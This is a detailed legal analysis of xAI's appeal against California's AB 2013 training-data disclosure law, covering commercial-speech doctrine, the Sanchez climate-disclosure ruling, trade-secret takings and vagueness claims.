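*Sanchez* may matter most because the court compared several disclosures in one opinion and separated those that California could require from those it probably couldn't. The ruling came nine days before xAI's argument and after the final brief, dated 4 September, so neither side could discuss it in its briefs. Federal appeal rules let a party send the judges a short letter about a new decision, but no published account of xAI's appeal mentions one. The panel must follow *Sanchez* even if neither side sent a letter.

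The case concerns two California laws from 2023. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue that do business in the state to report their greenhouse gas emissions every year. As Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains, the law divides emissions into three groups:

- Scope 1 emissions come directly from sources that the company owns or controls, such as its furnaces and vehicles.
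- Scope 2 emissions come from the electricity, steam, heating or cooling that the company buys and uses.
- Scope 3 emissions come from other sources up and down the supply chain that the company doesn't own or directly control, such as its suppliers and customers.

The other law, SB 261, requires companies with revenue above $500 million to publish a report every two years on the financial risks climate change poses to them. The court put the number of affected companies at roughly 1,971 for SB 253 and 2,675 for SB 261, according to The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026).

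The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups sued. The Climate Litigation Database's *Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America v. Sanchez* quotes their complaint that the laws were "compelling them to speak the State's preferred views on climate change". A trial judge refused to block either law. He considered both sets of reports commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, according to Justia's *U.S. Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit* (2026), and also relied on *Zauderer* for SB 253.

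A divided Ninth Circuit panel agreed with him only in part:

| Report | Kind of speech | Test | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope 1 and 2 emissions | Commercial | Intermediate scrutiny | Constitutional |
| Scope 3 emissions | Non-commercial | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |
| SB 261 climate risks | Non-commercial | Strict scrutiny | Unconstitutional |

Judge Jacqueline Nguyen wrote the majority opinion, and Judge Mark Bennett concurred in the judgment in part and dissented in part. The Reuters report *Court blocks California from enforcing climate disclosure laws* (Stempel, 2026) called the decision a setback for California and a partial victory for the business groups. The part that California won may matter more for AB 2013.

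The majority treated Scope 1 and 2 reports as commercial speech because they state facts about emissions from "the reporting entities' own operations" and "bear on capital transactions", as quoted in WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026). High emissions may signal lower returns to an investor, so the court compared the reports to product warnings. It added that companies didn't have to accept blame, treat their emissions as a moral matter or endorse California's climate policy.

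The court applied intermediate scrutiny and accepted two of California's aims as substantial: giving investors information that companies already had, and reducing emissions. It relied on studies in which emissions fell by roughly 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and 2 reporting. It rejected the challengers' arguments that California could have covered only public companies or estimated the emissions itself. It did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

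California's third aim was to prevent companies from misleading people about their environmental record. Morrison Foerster notes that the court rejected this aim because the state had not shown that companies talking about climate change routinely misled people. The Scope 1 and 2 reporting requirements survived anyway. That hurts xAI's argument about *Zauderer*, which depends on the absence of deception. Even if *Zauderer* did require deception, AB 2013 could pass intermediate scrutiny without deception.

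### What separated the permitted reports from the blocked ones

The permitted reports stated facts about the company's own operations, and those facts were closely enough connected to a transaction, in this case investment. Scope 3 reports also consisted of emissions numbers, but the court found that they described "diffuse third-party conduct" and had too little to do with the reporting company's operations or with capital transactions.

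SB 261 had a different defect. A climate-risk report would be about the company itself, but the company would have to predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to its reputation, and say how climate change should affect its business model and strategy. The majority called these "subjective ideological assessments" and said that the law made companies answer "a speculative and contested policy question". *X Corp.* had similarly distinguished describing a service from expressing a view about controversial content.

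The court classed the Scope 3 and SB 261 reports as non-commercial speech, so California had to meet strict scrutiny, a much harder test. Companies would have to gather Scope 3 data from suppliers or rely on industry averages, and the court doubted that the results would be accurate enough to justify the requirement. It suggested voluntary reporting or state-generated estimates instead. The objection that California could produce its own estimates had failed against the Scope 1 and 2 reports, because intermediate scrutiny doesn't require a state to choose the least restrictive option, but it helped the challengers win under strict scrutiny, which does.

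The level of scrutiny could also matter for xAI's suggestion that model cards and outside tests would serve customers better than training-data summaries. Under strict scrutiny, the existence of those alternatives might defeat AB 2013, but under intermediate scrutiny, California would have a good answer if it could show that the summaries give customers something that model cards and tests don't.

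xAI can use the third-party part of *Sanchez* too. Most of the text, images and code in a typical training dataset comes from other people, and xAI could say that describing it resembles reporting on the emissions of suppliers. But Scope 2 is a problem for that argument. When a company buys electricity, the emissions usually come from a power station that somebody else owns. The court nevertheless treated Scope 2 emissions as part of the company's own operations. Training data looks more like purchased electricity than like a supplier's emissions, because the developer obtains the data and uses them to make its product.

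*Sanchez* was about investors, while AB 2013 is about people who use AI systems. xAI could argue that the court accepted emissions reports because they affect financial returns, and that no similar link exists for training data. This doesn't seem very persuasive, because if information about a factory's emissions can be commercial when it helps someone decide whether to invest in the company, information about what went into a product should be at least as easy to connect to buying the product. California still has to show that the connection is real for the information AB 2013 requires.

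### Sorting AB 2013's twelve topics

A court applying these rulings to AB 2013 could ask whether each disclosure describes the developer's own conduct, whether it calls for facts or opinions, and whether it matters to someone choosing a product. The comparison below assumes that a "high-level summary" is enough, as the statute provides. It splits the data-cleaning topic into two parts because they call for different kinds of answer.

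| What the developer discloses | Closest comparison | Assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 3. Number of data points | Scope 1 and 2 quantities | Close to permitted |
| 6. Whether it bought or licensed the data | Oregon's cost information | Close to permitted |
| 8. Whether the data include aggregate consumer information | Scope 2, an input it uses | Close to permitted |
| 9a. Whether it cleaned or modified the data | Scope 1, its own activity | Close to permitted |
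| 10. Collection period | Scope 1, its own activity | Close to permitted |
| 11. Dates of first use | Scope 1, its own activity | Close to permitted, but with a weaker link to a purchase |
| 12. Use of synthetic data generation | Scope 1, its own activity | Close to permitted |
| 1. Sources or owners | Scope 2, or Scope 3 if it must trace many owners | Probably permitted; contestable in detail |
| 4. Types of data points | Scope 1, or *X Corp.* if it must define contested labels | Probably permitted; contestable in detail |
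| 5. Copyright, trademark and patent status | Scope 2, or Scope 3 if it must investigate each work | Probably permitted; contestable in detail |
| 7. Whether the data include personal information | Scope 2, an input it uses | Probably permitted; contestable if it must check every record |
| 9b. Why it cleaned or modified the data | Oregon's price factors, or *X Corp.* | Contestable |
| 2. How the datasets further the system's purpose | Oregon's price factors, or SB 261 | Most contestable |

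On this reading, no topic clearly belongs with the blocked reports. Most require the developer to disclose facts about its own actions that it knows or could find out. That favours California, although the contestable topics deserve a closer look.

**How the datasets further the system's purpose.** xAI's best comparison is with SB 261, which the court blocked partly because companies would have to explain how climate change should affect their plans. AB 2013 also requires companies to link facts to their goals, and xAI could argue that choosing data to suit a purpose involves judgement. For example, if xAI included posts from X to make Grok less deferential to mainstream news outlets, explaining that choice would express an opinion about the media.

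But AB 2013 only requires a developer to explain how its data serve a purpose it has already chosen. The developer doesn't have to say whether that purpose is a good one, and the law doesn't mention any controversial subject. A company could truthfully say that it used a broad range of web text so that its model could answer general questions. The requirement resembles Oregon's rule that companies state the factors behind a price increase, which also makes them explain a past business decision. *Stolfi* upheld Oregon's reporting rules without making an exception for that item. xAI would have a stronger argument if California rejected general answers and demanded a justification for each dataset.

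If a developer cleaned its data to remove what it regards as hate speech, explaining why would reveal something about its view of offensive content, which was the concern in *X Corp.* But AB 587 made companies address categories the state had picked and supply any definitions they used. Under AB 2013, a developer can describe its filter in its own words, and the statute doesn't expressly require it to define its terms. In *X Corp.*, the court mentioned a less restrictive alternative in which companies would disclose whether they moderate a category, but not how they define it. The court didn't rule that a state could compel even that disclosure, so xAI would still have an argument.

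The requirement to describe types of data points could raise the same difficulty. Developers sometimes train safety filters on examples that people have labelled "hateful" or "not hateful", and the statute requires them to disclose the types of label used. But naming these labels discloses less than explaining what counts as hateful.

The disclosures about sources, owners and copyright involve third parties. A developer that collects text from millions of websites knows where the text came from, but it may not know who owns every page or whether someone holds a copyright in it. If California required a list of owners, the developer would have to investigate third parties or guess, and the Scope 3 ruling would become much more relevant. The statute avoids most of this difficulty by asking for the "sources *or* owners" of datasets. On copyright, it requires only a yes or no, and for a model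 trained on a large part of the web the answer is almost certainly yes.

The limited detail that AB 2013 requires also affects how useful the disclosures are. Popular AI gives the example of an illustrator who wants to know whether Grok trained on her drawings. A summary may give her a source and a collection period to check, but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works. A list would help her more, but requiring one would also strengthen xAI's arguments about burdens and third parties.

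Personal information in training data also concerns other people, but the developer chose to use data that contain it. Confirming in general terms that the data include personal information is stating a fact about the product. The statute doesn't require developers to search every record for names and addresses, and such a requirement would be harder to defend, particularly for older datasets.

Some of the topics that look safest as statements of fact may matter little to customers. A customer might care about the collection period because it indicates how current a model's knowledge is, but it is less obvious why they would care when a developer first used a dataset or how many data points it contains. xAI could use *Sanchez* to argue that a disclosure must relate to a transaction as well as be factual. California could reply that a buyer needs several of the twelve topics together to understand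 a dataset. *Stolfi* gives that reply some support, since the court upheld Oregon's reporting requirement even though patients were unlikely to use every figure reported.

A smaller developer might have a better argument from *Sanchez* than xAI does. If "datasets used in the development" includes data that the original developer used, a small firm that modifies another company's model might have to describe datasets it has never seen and ask that company for the details. That would be much like Scope 3 reporting. xAI trains its own models, so it largely avoids this problem.

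The panel doesn't have to judge all twelve topics together. In *X Corp.* and *Sanchez*, the court treated different parts of a law differently and sent the cases back for the trial judges to decide whether the remaining parts could stand alone. It could do the same with AB 2013 if it objected to the explanations of purpose but not to the factual topics. However, xAI is asking to be free of the whole law, which a successful objection to one or two topics would not achieve by itself.

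## What the trial judge ruled and what the appeal judges asked

Judge Bernal agreed with xAI that a law like AB 2013 normally faces strict scrutiny, but he ruled for California because he thought the training-data summaries were probably commercial speech. He wrote his order eight months before *Sanchez*, the climate-reporting decision, and drew instead on *Stolfi*, the Oregon drug-pricing case.

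### Why the judge treated the summaries as commercial speech

According to PPC Land, Bernal first considered who would receive the information. Some laws make companies report to the government, while others make them speak directly to the public. He put AB 2013 in the second group. He read *Stolfi* as generally requiring strict scrutiny for direct disclosures to the public, unless the speech is commercial.

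xAI can argue that *Stolfi* is a poor match for its case because Oregon's drug manufacturers send their reports to a state agency, while California's AI developers post their summaries on their own websites. But that difference may help California more, because a summary that customers can read before they choose a product looks more like a label than a regulatory filing does.

To decide whether the summaries were commercial speech, Bernal considered the three features from *Bolger*, the case about contraception pamphlets, but treated them as guideposts that aren't decisive outside advertising. He gave more weight to whether the information tells actual or potential parties to a transaction about that transaction. He thought it did, because it helps them choose between one AI model and a competitor's. The Volokh Conspiracy quotes him as recalling that commercial speech "furthers the consumer's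 interest in the free flow of commercial information".

Bernal also rejected xAI's argument that California's real aim was to influence models' output, because he found nothing in the statute's language to suggest it. That finding separates AB 2013 from the social media law in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, which named the contested subjects companies had to report on.

California's argument on appeal has made this part of the ruling a little harder to defend. According to Popular AI, the state says the summaries will help people assess where a system's biases or limitations might come from. xAI can cite that as evidence that bias was part of the law's purpose from the start, and California can't easily say that the law has nothing to do with bias. The state can reasonably answer that customers may want to know about bias whatever the government thinks of it, and that AB 2013 doesn't tell developers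 which biases to remove.

### The interest he accepted and the evidence he found missing

Having classified the summaries as commercial speech, Bernal applied intermediate scrutiny. PPC Land reports that California had asked for this test in the trial court, although the state now wants the appeal judges to use a more lenient one. (PPC Land also says that xAI urged the judge to apply *Zauderer* as a stricter test. That is a mistake, since *Zauderer* is the lenient test and xAI was asking for strict scrutiny.)

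Bernal accepted consumer choice as the state's interest. California's legislature had said it wanted people to make informed decisions about the AI systems they buy and use. xAI replied that no consumer could usefully evaluate a model from information about its training datasets, which Bernal found hard to believe.

His answer depends more on common sense than on proof that people read the summaries. The Supreme Court permits some reasoning of this kind. In *Florida Bar v. Went For It* (1995), a case about lawyers who wrote to accident victims to offer their services, the Court said that a state could justify a restriction on commercial speech with studies from elsewhere, or even with history, consensus and "simple common sense". xAI's claim about consumers is also so broad that California only needs to point to some who could use the information, such as a company choosing a model for its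 staff, to defeat it.

Bernal was less sure about the last part of the test, whether the law is more extensive than necessary, and acknowledged that the record was underdeveloped on this point. The missing evidence could cover whether model cards already give customers the same information, or whether anyone benefits from summaries of models that few people still use.

Two Supreme Court cases suggest that a gap in the evidence about AB 2013's scope should count against California, even though xAI asked for the injunction. In *Edenfield v. Fane* (1993), the Court held that a government restricting commercial speech must justify the restriction with more than speculation. In *Gonzales v. O Centro* (2006), a case about a church that used a hallucinogenic tea, the Court said that the burdens of proof at the injunction stage follow the burdens at trial.

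This may be the most vulnerable part of the free-speech ruling. California could respond that the law needs only a reasonable fit between its aim and its requirements, and that the fit is clear from the text, which requires only a high-level summary. It could also argue that xAI must first identify a real burden on its speech. California's argument is strongest for the brief factual topics and weaker for the requirement to cover every model released since 2022, since the statute doesn't explain why customers need information about discontinued systems.

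### A "distinct possibility" of success

Near the end of his order, Bernal wrote that xAI had "demonstrated a distinct possibility of prevailing on the merits", MLex reported. PPC Land connects the remark to the speech claim. Bernal still denied the injunction because xAI had to show that it was likely to succeed. He also thought xAI's trade-secret claim was too general and its vagueness claim was premature.

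California won the order, but the judge who ruled for it remarked that the state might lose the case. Insurance Journal's *xAI Loses Bid to Halt California AI Data Disclosure Law* (2026) quotes a spokesperson for California's Department of Justice celebrating a "key win". LawAI, the Institute for Law & AI, thought the judge's remark tempered the victory.

The remark matters legally because the Ninth Circuit recognises a second route to an injunction. In *Alliance for the Wild Rockies v. Cottrell* (2011), the court confirmed that a plaintiff that hasn't shown it will probably succeed can still win an injunction by raising "serious questions" about the merits, if the balance of hardships tips sharply in its favour. The plaintiff must also show likely irreparable harm and that an injunction would serve the public interest.

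An earlier Ninth Circuit decision, *Republic of the Philippines v. Marcos* (1988), described serious questions as those that offer a "fair chance of success". The distinct possibility Bernal mentioned sounds very much like a fair chance, which gives xAI a good basis for arguing that it has met the merits part of this easier standard, at least on speech.

xAI's motion listed the four requirements of the stricter route, and an appeal court may decline to consider an argument that a party didn't raise in the trial court. Even if the judges did consider the less strict route, xAI would need strong evidence of hardship, and the summary it has already posted makes that evidence harder to supply.

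### How the appeal judges review the order

The Ninth Circuit reviews the denial of a preliminary injunction for abuse of discretion. Applying the wrong legal rule counts as an abuse of discretion. The appeal judges decide legal questions for themselves, but they defer to the trial judge's findings of fact unless those are clearly wrong.

Most of Bernal's free-speech ruling concerns questions of law, so the panel can decide afresh whether the summaries are commercial speech, which test applies and who bears the burden when evidence is missing. It would owe more deference to a finding about how many customers read the summaries or how long one takes to prepare, but the early record contains little evidence on either.

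xAI has asked for a thorough review. Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*, quotes the company as calling the decision "flawed from top to bottom". But a mistake by Bernal wouldn't be enough for xAI to win. The judges can uphold an order for any reason that the record supports, so they could reject his use of intermediate scrutiny and still rule for California under *Zauderer*. They could also accept intermediate scrutiny but disagree with him about the consequences of the thin record.

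The standard of review requires appeal judges to defer little to the trial judge on these questions. In *X Corp.*, the Ninth Circuit decided for itself that the reports were not commercial speech, which removed the basis for the trial judge's denial of an injunction.

### What xAI's posted summary does to its claim of harm

The summary xAI posted as a precaution lists broad categories of data, including public internet data and third-party material, according to Popular AI. The summary helped xAI's argument for standing but is likely to hurt its claim of irreparable harm.

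To have standing, xAI needed a credible threat of enforcement. Bernal found one because the company had complied only partly, it evidently did not want to disclose more, and the state would not rule out taking action against it. He had asked California for a further filing after the February hearing. *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reports xAI's complaint that the state, in its response, did not properly tell the court and the company whether it planned any enforcement.

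A credible threat is enough to bring a lawsuit, but not to get an injunction. The Supreme Court held in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008) that a plaintiff seeking one must show that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. California's refusal to rule out action is weaker evidence of likely harm than a letter calling xAI's summary inadequate would be.

xAI is therefore in an awkward position on trade secrets, since it says that the posted summary reveals none. It has to show that California is likely to demand more, and that the additional detail would expose the information that it calls "fiercely protected" in its motion, according to Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* (2026).

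According to Popular AI, xAI argues in its reply brief that even a partial account of its sources could show rivals what data to collect. This could be true of a list of named suppliers or specialist datasets. It is less plausible for a statement that Grok learned partly from the public internet, and xAI has already published something close to that.

The free-speech harm is different because xAI objects to having to make the statement at all. A company that publishes a summary under protest has still been made to speak, and AB 2013 requires new documentation with each substantial update. *Elrod v. Burns* (1976), a case about public employees who faced dismissal over their party affiliation, supports xAI's position. A plurality of the Supreme Court said there that even a brief loss of First Amendment freedom is irreparable. If xAI is probably right about the First Amendment, its posted summary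 does little to weaken its claim of this kind of harm.

xAI also relies on the cost of compliance. Financial losses don't usually justify an injunction, because a plaintiff can recover them later. States, however, are generally immune from damages claims in federal court, so xAI probably couldn't recover its costs from California. That makes the argument legitimate, but an injunction can prevent only future costs, and xAI has already paid for the summary it posted. It would have to estimate what more California is likely to require and how much that would cost.

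These weaknesses matter most if xAI uses the "serious questions" route. It would have to show that hardship tips *sharply* in its favour, even though it is already complying in some form and says it has given away no secrets. California would add that an injunction harms the state by blocking enforcement of its law, and harms customers by depriving them of information. California could also point out that xAI waited 15 months after the governor signed AB 2013 before suing, although xAI can answer that its duty to publish began only in January 2026.

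The accounts of Bernal's order describe a ruling on likelihood of success but don't mention a separate decision about harm. If the panel disagrees with him on the merits, it could consider the remaining requirements itself or send the case back for him to consider them.

### The hearing in Pasadena

Judges Rawlinson, Smith and Forrest heard the appeal for 46 minutes in Pasadena on 18 November 2026. Two of the questions concerned what the public may learn about an AI system and how far a state may go in making a company disclose it.

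Judge Rawlinson raised the issue of what citizens may reasonably know. The answer depends partly on whether the court sees those citizens as customers. Bernal upheld the disclosures at this stage because they help people choose between products. The brief from Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology describes some people who easily fit that reasoning, such as parents who want to know whether the chatbots on their children's phones were trained on datasets known to contain child sexual abuse material. It also mentions creative workers who care whether developers paid artists for training data. But an artist may want that information to seek payment, without intending to use the model.

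The artist's interest may be reasonable, but it fits less well within commercial speech. By relying on a broad public right to know, California would also move back towards the general appeal to transparency that failed in *X Corp.* The state has a stronger argument if it says that customers need the summaries and treats the benefit to artists and researchers as additional. Courts have upheld food labels that are useful to journalists and scientists as well as shoppers, and nobody thinks the wider audience makes a label less commercial.

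According to Popular AI, which cites Reuters, Judge Danielle Forrest asked California's lawyer where the state's power to demand information ends. Her question resembles xAI's complaint that California's view of commercial speech has no limit, and Bernal's broad approach makes her question hard to answer. Some customers would like to know how much electricity a model uses for each answer, how much the people who labelled its data earned, or which engineers worked on it.

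If the category were limited to facts about the product, it would probably include electricity use and exclude an engineer's political opinions. The labellers' wages are harder to place, because they concern production but customers learn nothing from them about how the model performs. The distinction in *Sanchez* between a company's own operations and the conduct of distant third parties could serve as a similar limit.

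California could also argue that the category of commercial speech can be broad because the next stage of the analysis imposes limits too. A requirement to name every engineer might concern a product and still fail intermediate scrutiny, because it would reveal a lot about employees and do little to help customers. *Zauderer* also rules out unduly burdensome disclosures. This argument is probably the better answer, because it doesn't make everything depend on the definition of commercial speech. But the judges would have to apply the later stage seriously, and the record is thin on whether AB 2013 requires too much disclosure.

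Judge Forrest's question is also relevant to the statute's open-ended list of topics. California could offer a clearer limit by accepting that a developer complies if it addresses the twelve listed topics in general terms. That concession would make the law easier to defend but harder to enforce aggressively later.

### What the questions can and cannot predict

Judge Forrest was concerned enough about the limit of California's power to ask where it ends, but her question isn't enough to predict her vote. She might intend to vote for California and want a limit to put in the opinion, or she might doubt that any limit exists. Judges also ask questions to persuade colleagues or to find out whether a lawyer will give up a weak point.

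The climate case is a useful comparison because it was also an appeal from a judge's refusal to block California disclosure laws. Pillsbury's *Ninth Circuit Oral Argument Highlights* (2026) says that the judges in that case focused on whether the laws compelled speech and whether the speech was commercial. The ruling did depend on whether each report was commercial speech, but the judges' questions didn't show that the court would allow two kinds of emissions report and block a third.

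Oral argument was also an unreliable guide to the ruling in *X Corp.*, which a Ninth Circuit panel heard alongside *NetChoice v. Bonta* in July 2024. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Signals Mixed Bag for Litigants in NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024) noted that the judges seemed influenced by a recent Supreme Court decision that made it harder to challenge a law on its face. That impression fit the result in *NetChoice*, where the panel lifted much of the injunction because the trial judge had not done the analysis the Supreme Court required, but in *X Corp.* the panel accepted a facial challenge and ruled for the company.

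The time between argument and decision is also hard to predict. The *X Corp.* ruling came about seven weeks after the hearing. In the climate case, the judges heard argument on 9 January 2026, according to White & Case's *California climate disclosure laws*, and ruled exactly ten months later. At those intervals, a decision in xAI's appeal would come between early January and mid-September 2027. CAIDP had expected one before the end of 2026, which is still possible, but the court has no fixed deadline.

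## The trade-secret and vagueness claims

xAI could win this lawsuit without changing the free-speech rules for disclosure laws. If a court held that AB 2013 takes trade secrets without payment, or that developers can't tell what it requires, the reasons would mostly be specific to AB 2013. California put no protection for trade secrets into the law, applied it to models already on the market and left its main terms undefined. Other legislatures can avoid those features, and some already have. They would find it much harder to draft around a ruling that a state can't compel this kind of speech.

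### What counts as a trade secret

Federal and California law define a trade secret in nearly the same way. The information must be valuable because it is secret, and its owner must have tried to keep it secret. xAI should meet the second condition easily. It says in its injunction motion that employees sign confidentiality terms and can open only the datasets they need for a project, and that it tests its defences with simulated breaches.

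It is harder to show that the information is valuable because it is secret. xAI gives the example of legal data. Many developers might collect court opinions from the courts' own websites, while one also uses a less obvious source, such as the legal website Justia. A rival that learned of the extra source could collect the same material. Both sources are public, but courts accept that a novel combination of public information can be a trade secret.

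The bigger difficulty for xAI's trade-secret claim is that the required disclosures are general. *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency* (Hattingh, 2026) points out that specific instructions, such as a recipe, are easier to protect than general descriptions. A developer with a new method of filtering data can disclose that it filters data without revealing the method. xAI replies that courts have issued orders to protect AI training data in other lawsuits, including one against OpenAI. But an order protecting the datasets doesn't establish that a general description of them is also a trade secret.

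xAI's own motion narrows the dispute. On intellectual property, personal information, consumer information and data cleaning, it says that the law would take its secrets only if California demanded more than a yes or no. That leaves the sources, sizes, types and purposes of its datasets as the core of the claim.

### When a trade secret is property

*Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) established that the Fifth Amendment can protect a trade secret as property. It also showed the limits of that protection. Monsanto had given the federal government test data on its pesticides so that it could register them for sale. Congress later changed what officials could do with such data, including when they could disclose it to the public. For the Supreme Court, the outcome depended on when Monsanto had submitted the data:

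- Before October 1972, the pesticide law promised no confidentiality, so Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of it.
- From then until September 1978, companies could mark data as trade secrets, and the law barred officials from disclosing them. Breaking that promise could be a taking.
- After September 1978, the amended law told companies in advance what officials might disclose. A company that still chose to register a pesticide had accepted those terms.

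A company can own a trade secret and still have no claim when a law makes it public, because the company also needs a reasonable expectation that the government would not force its disclosure.

### Per se and regulatory takings

A per se taking occurs when the government appropriates or physically invades property, and the government must pay the owner no matter how good its reasons are. In *Cedar Point Nursery v. Hassid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that California had appropriated farm owners' right to keep people out by requiring them to let union organisers onto their land at certain times.

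A regulatory taking occurs when a rule leaves the owner in possession of the property but restricts its use too severely. Courts usually weigh the rule's economic impact, how far it upsets the reasonable expectations behind an investment, and the character of the government's action. These factors come from *Penn Central* (1978), in which the owner of Grand Central Terminal unsuccessfully challenged New York City's refusal to let it build an office tower on top.

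xAI argues for both kinds but prefers the first, which would spare it the balancing. A secret is worth nothing, it says, without the right to exclude others, which *Monsanto* called "central to the very definition of the property interest". Hattingh knows of no case in which anyone has won a per se claim over a trade secret. He thinks that xAI would have to show that AB 2013 makes it disclose the secret itself, because clues or partial disclosure wouldn't be enough.

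The Ninth Circuit's takings ruling in the Oregon drug-pricing case, *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi* (2025), makes the per se theory even harder to sustain. The court treated the manufacturers' claim as a regulatory takings claim and found that none of the *Penn Central* factors supported it.

However, *Stolfi* doesn't settle xAI's regulatory claim. The manufacturers challenged Oregon's law on its face, while xAI challenges AB 2013 as applied to its own data. Oregon's agency also may not post a trade secret unless the public interest requires it, a safeguard that California lacks. By May 2020, manufacturers had made 4,865 trade-secret claims in 1,112 reports. According to the Ninth Circuit, Oregon had never disclosed information that a company claimed as a trade secret.

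Judge Bea dissented on free speech but agreed that the takings claim failed. He reasoned that Oregon's trade-secret laws had long contained a public-interest exception, so companies could not reasonably expect absolute protection. xAI can argue that California gave it no comparable warning. California would answer that it already requires disclosures about products such as cookware, pesticides and cleaning supplies.

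### The cigarette-ingredient case

*Philip Morris v. Reilly* (2002) shows how xAI could win. Massachusetts required tobacco companies to report the additives in each brand in order of quantity, and health officials could publish the lists if that might reduce health risks. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, held that the law would take the companies' trade secrets without compensation. The lead opinion applied the *Penn Central* factors and required a state destroying valuable secrets to "show more than a possible beneficial effect".

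*Reilly* is awkward for those who defend AB 2013 by comparing its summaries to ingredient labels, because the secret in that case was an ingredient list. It also gives xAI an answer to the point about clues, at least for a regulatory taking. The ingredient lists weren't complete recipes, but they would have made it much easier for rivals to reverse engineer a brand. According to Popular AI, xAI argues similarly in its appeal reply that competitors could learn from even an incomplete list of its sources.

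But a ranked list of the additives in one brand of cigarettes reveals far more than a statement that a model was trained on public websites and licensed material. *Reilly* would be a close match only if California required developers to name their sources or give exact quantities. *Reilly* also does not bind the Ninth Circuit.

xAI also says that competitors are the main beneficiaries of AB 2013, so the law serves no "public use" and would be invalid even if California paid. *Monsanto* is a serious obstacle to that argument. The Court there accepted that a scheme letting rival pesticide makers rely on Monsanto's data could serve the public by avoiding duplicate research and increasing competition.

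The public benefit still matters when a court weighs the character of the state's action. Hattingh notes that collection dates can show users where a model's knowledge is out of date. He also notes that information about sources helps outsiders assess the risk of data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in training data. He concedes that these benefits are less immediate than those of a food label, and that California could have met some of the need by having developers report to regulators instead of the public.

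### Models released before the law existed

xAI's expectations of secrecy were probably strongest for its earliest work. A legislator introduced AB 2013 only in January 2024, after xAI had released its first model.

| Model | Release | Status of AB 2013 at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | November 2023 | Not yet introduced |
| Grok-2 | August 2024 | Before the legislature |
| Grok-3 | February 2025 | Signed, not yet in force |
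| Grok-4 | July 2025 | Signed, not yet in force |

For Grok-1, California can't easily argue that xAI accepted disclosure as a condition of doing business in the state. Hattingh agrees that this defence is considerably weaker for past releases, because a developer can no longer choose to stay out of the market.

California can answer that the company in *Monsanto* lost its claim for the first period, when the law did not promise confidentiality. But Monsanto had given its data to a government agency without that promise, whereas xAI kept its information to itself and relied on ordinary trade-secret law. Hattingh replies that AI regulation was in its infancy in 2023 and that no sensible developer could have assumed that none would follow. That is a fair point about regulation in general, but it is less convincing for a duty to publish facts about a model already on sale.

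The older models raise a different problem for xAI. Its expectations were strongest for those models, but the economic harm from disclosure is probably smallest, since a rival is unlikely to gain much in late 2026 from learning which sources went into Grok-1. xAI could respond that it reused the same data in later models. If so, when it assembled each dataset may matter more than when it released the model, and it would need evidence about particular datasets.

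For models released since January 2026, California can rely on the third period in *Monsanto*, because xAI knew the terms. xAI's best reply is *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), in which the Supreme Court refused to treat permission to sell raisins as a special benefit that the government could exchange for part of the crop. The Court distinguished *Monsanto* as a case about dangerous pesticides, so xAI would have to persuade judges that chatbots are closer to raisins than to pesticides.

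### Why Judge Bernal rejected the takings claim

Judge Bernal wasn't satisfied that xAI had identified a trade secret, so he didn't decide what kind of taking AB 2013 might involve. The Ninth Circuit requires a company to describe its secrets precisely enough to distinguish them from general knowledge in the field. According to PPC Land, he found that xAI had not alleged that its datasets were unique, that they were meaningfully larger or smaller than its competitors', or that it cleaned them in a distinctive way. xAI had also acknowledged that many AI companies use some of the same datasets.

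xAI's 55-page complaint spoke of confidential information worth billions of dollars, according to PPC Land's *xAI sues California over law forcing AI firms to reveal training secrets*. But that is a claim about the industry's secrets in general. In its final brief before the February hearing, xAI listed how much data it uses, where it gets the data and the "unique make-up" of its datasets, as quoted in MLex's *xAI files reply, asks court to enjoin California AI data disclosure law* (2026). Those are categories in which a developer might have secrets, and every developer could give the same list.

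The ruling leaves xAI room to try again. *Trade Secrets 2026* (Nathan, Jameson and Hadzimehmodovic, 2026) quotes Bernal as accepting that datasets and details about them could "hypothetically" be trade secrets. Bernal objected to the company's "generalized, abstract" pleading. xAI can't describe a secret in a public filing without losing it, but courts regularly accept evidence of trade secrets under seal. The company could show a judge an unusual source, explain what it adds to Grok and identify the AB 2013 topic that would expose it. xAI can't normally add evidence on appeal, but it can do so when the case returns to the trial court.

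### Whether a taking would justify an injunction

If xAI has a valid takings claim, it might win money instead of an order blocking the law. The Fifth Amendment allows the government to take property for public use if it pays the owner. In *Knick v. Township of Scott* (2019), the Supreme Court said courts have no basis to stop a taking if the owner has an adequate way to get compensation.

xAI says that California provides no way to compensate it. AB 2013 contains none, but California's constitution allows owners to sue the state for the value of property it has taken, and the state can argue that this is enough. xAI cites *PhRMA v. Williams* (2023), about a Minnesota law that made manufacturers supply free insulin. The Eighth Circuit, the appeals court for that region, allowed them to seek an injunction because they would otherwise have had to sue again and again. AB 2013 requires new documentation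 with every substantial update, so xAI could make a similar argument. It could add that nobody can reliably put a price on a lost lead in AI.

### The vagueness test and the disputed words

A law is unconstitutionally vague if it doesn't give a person of ordinary intelligence fair notice of what it requires, or if it has so few standards that officials can enforce it arbitrarily. Courts apply this test more strictly when unclear wording might affect speech, and more leniently to business regulation with civil penalties. In *Village of Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982), a case about a shop that sold drug paraphernalia, the Supreme Court reasoned that businesses can be expected to consult the relevant law and may be able to ask officials to clarify it. AB 2013 regulates business by compelling speech, so xAI can argue for the stricter standard and California for the more lenient one.

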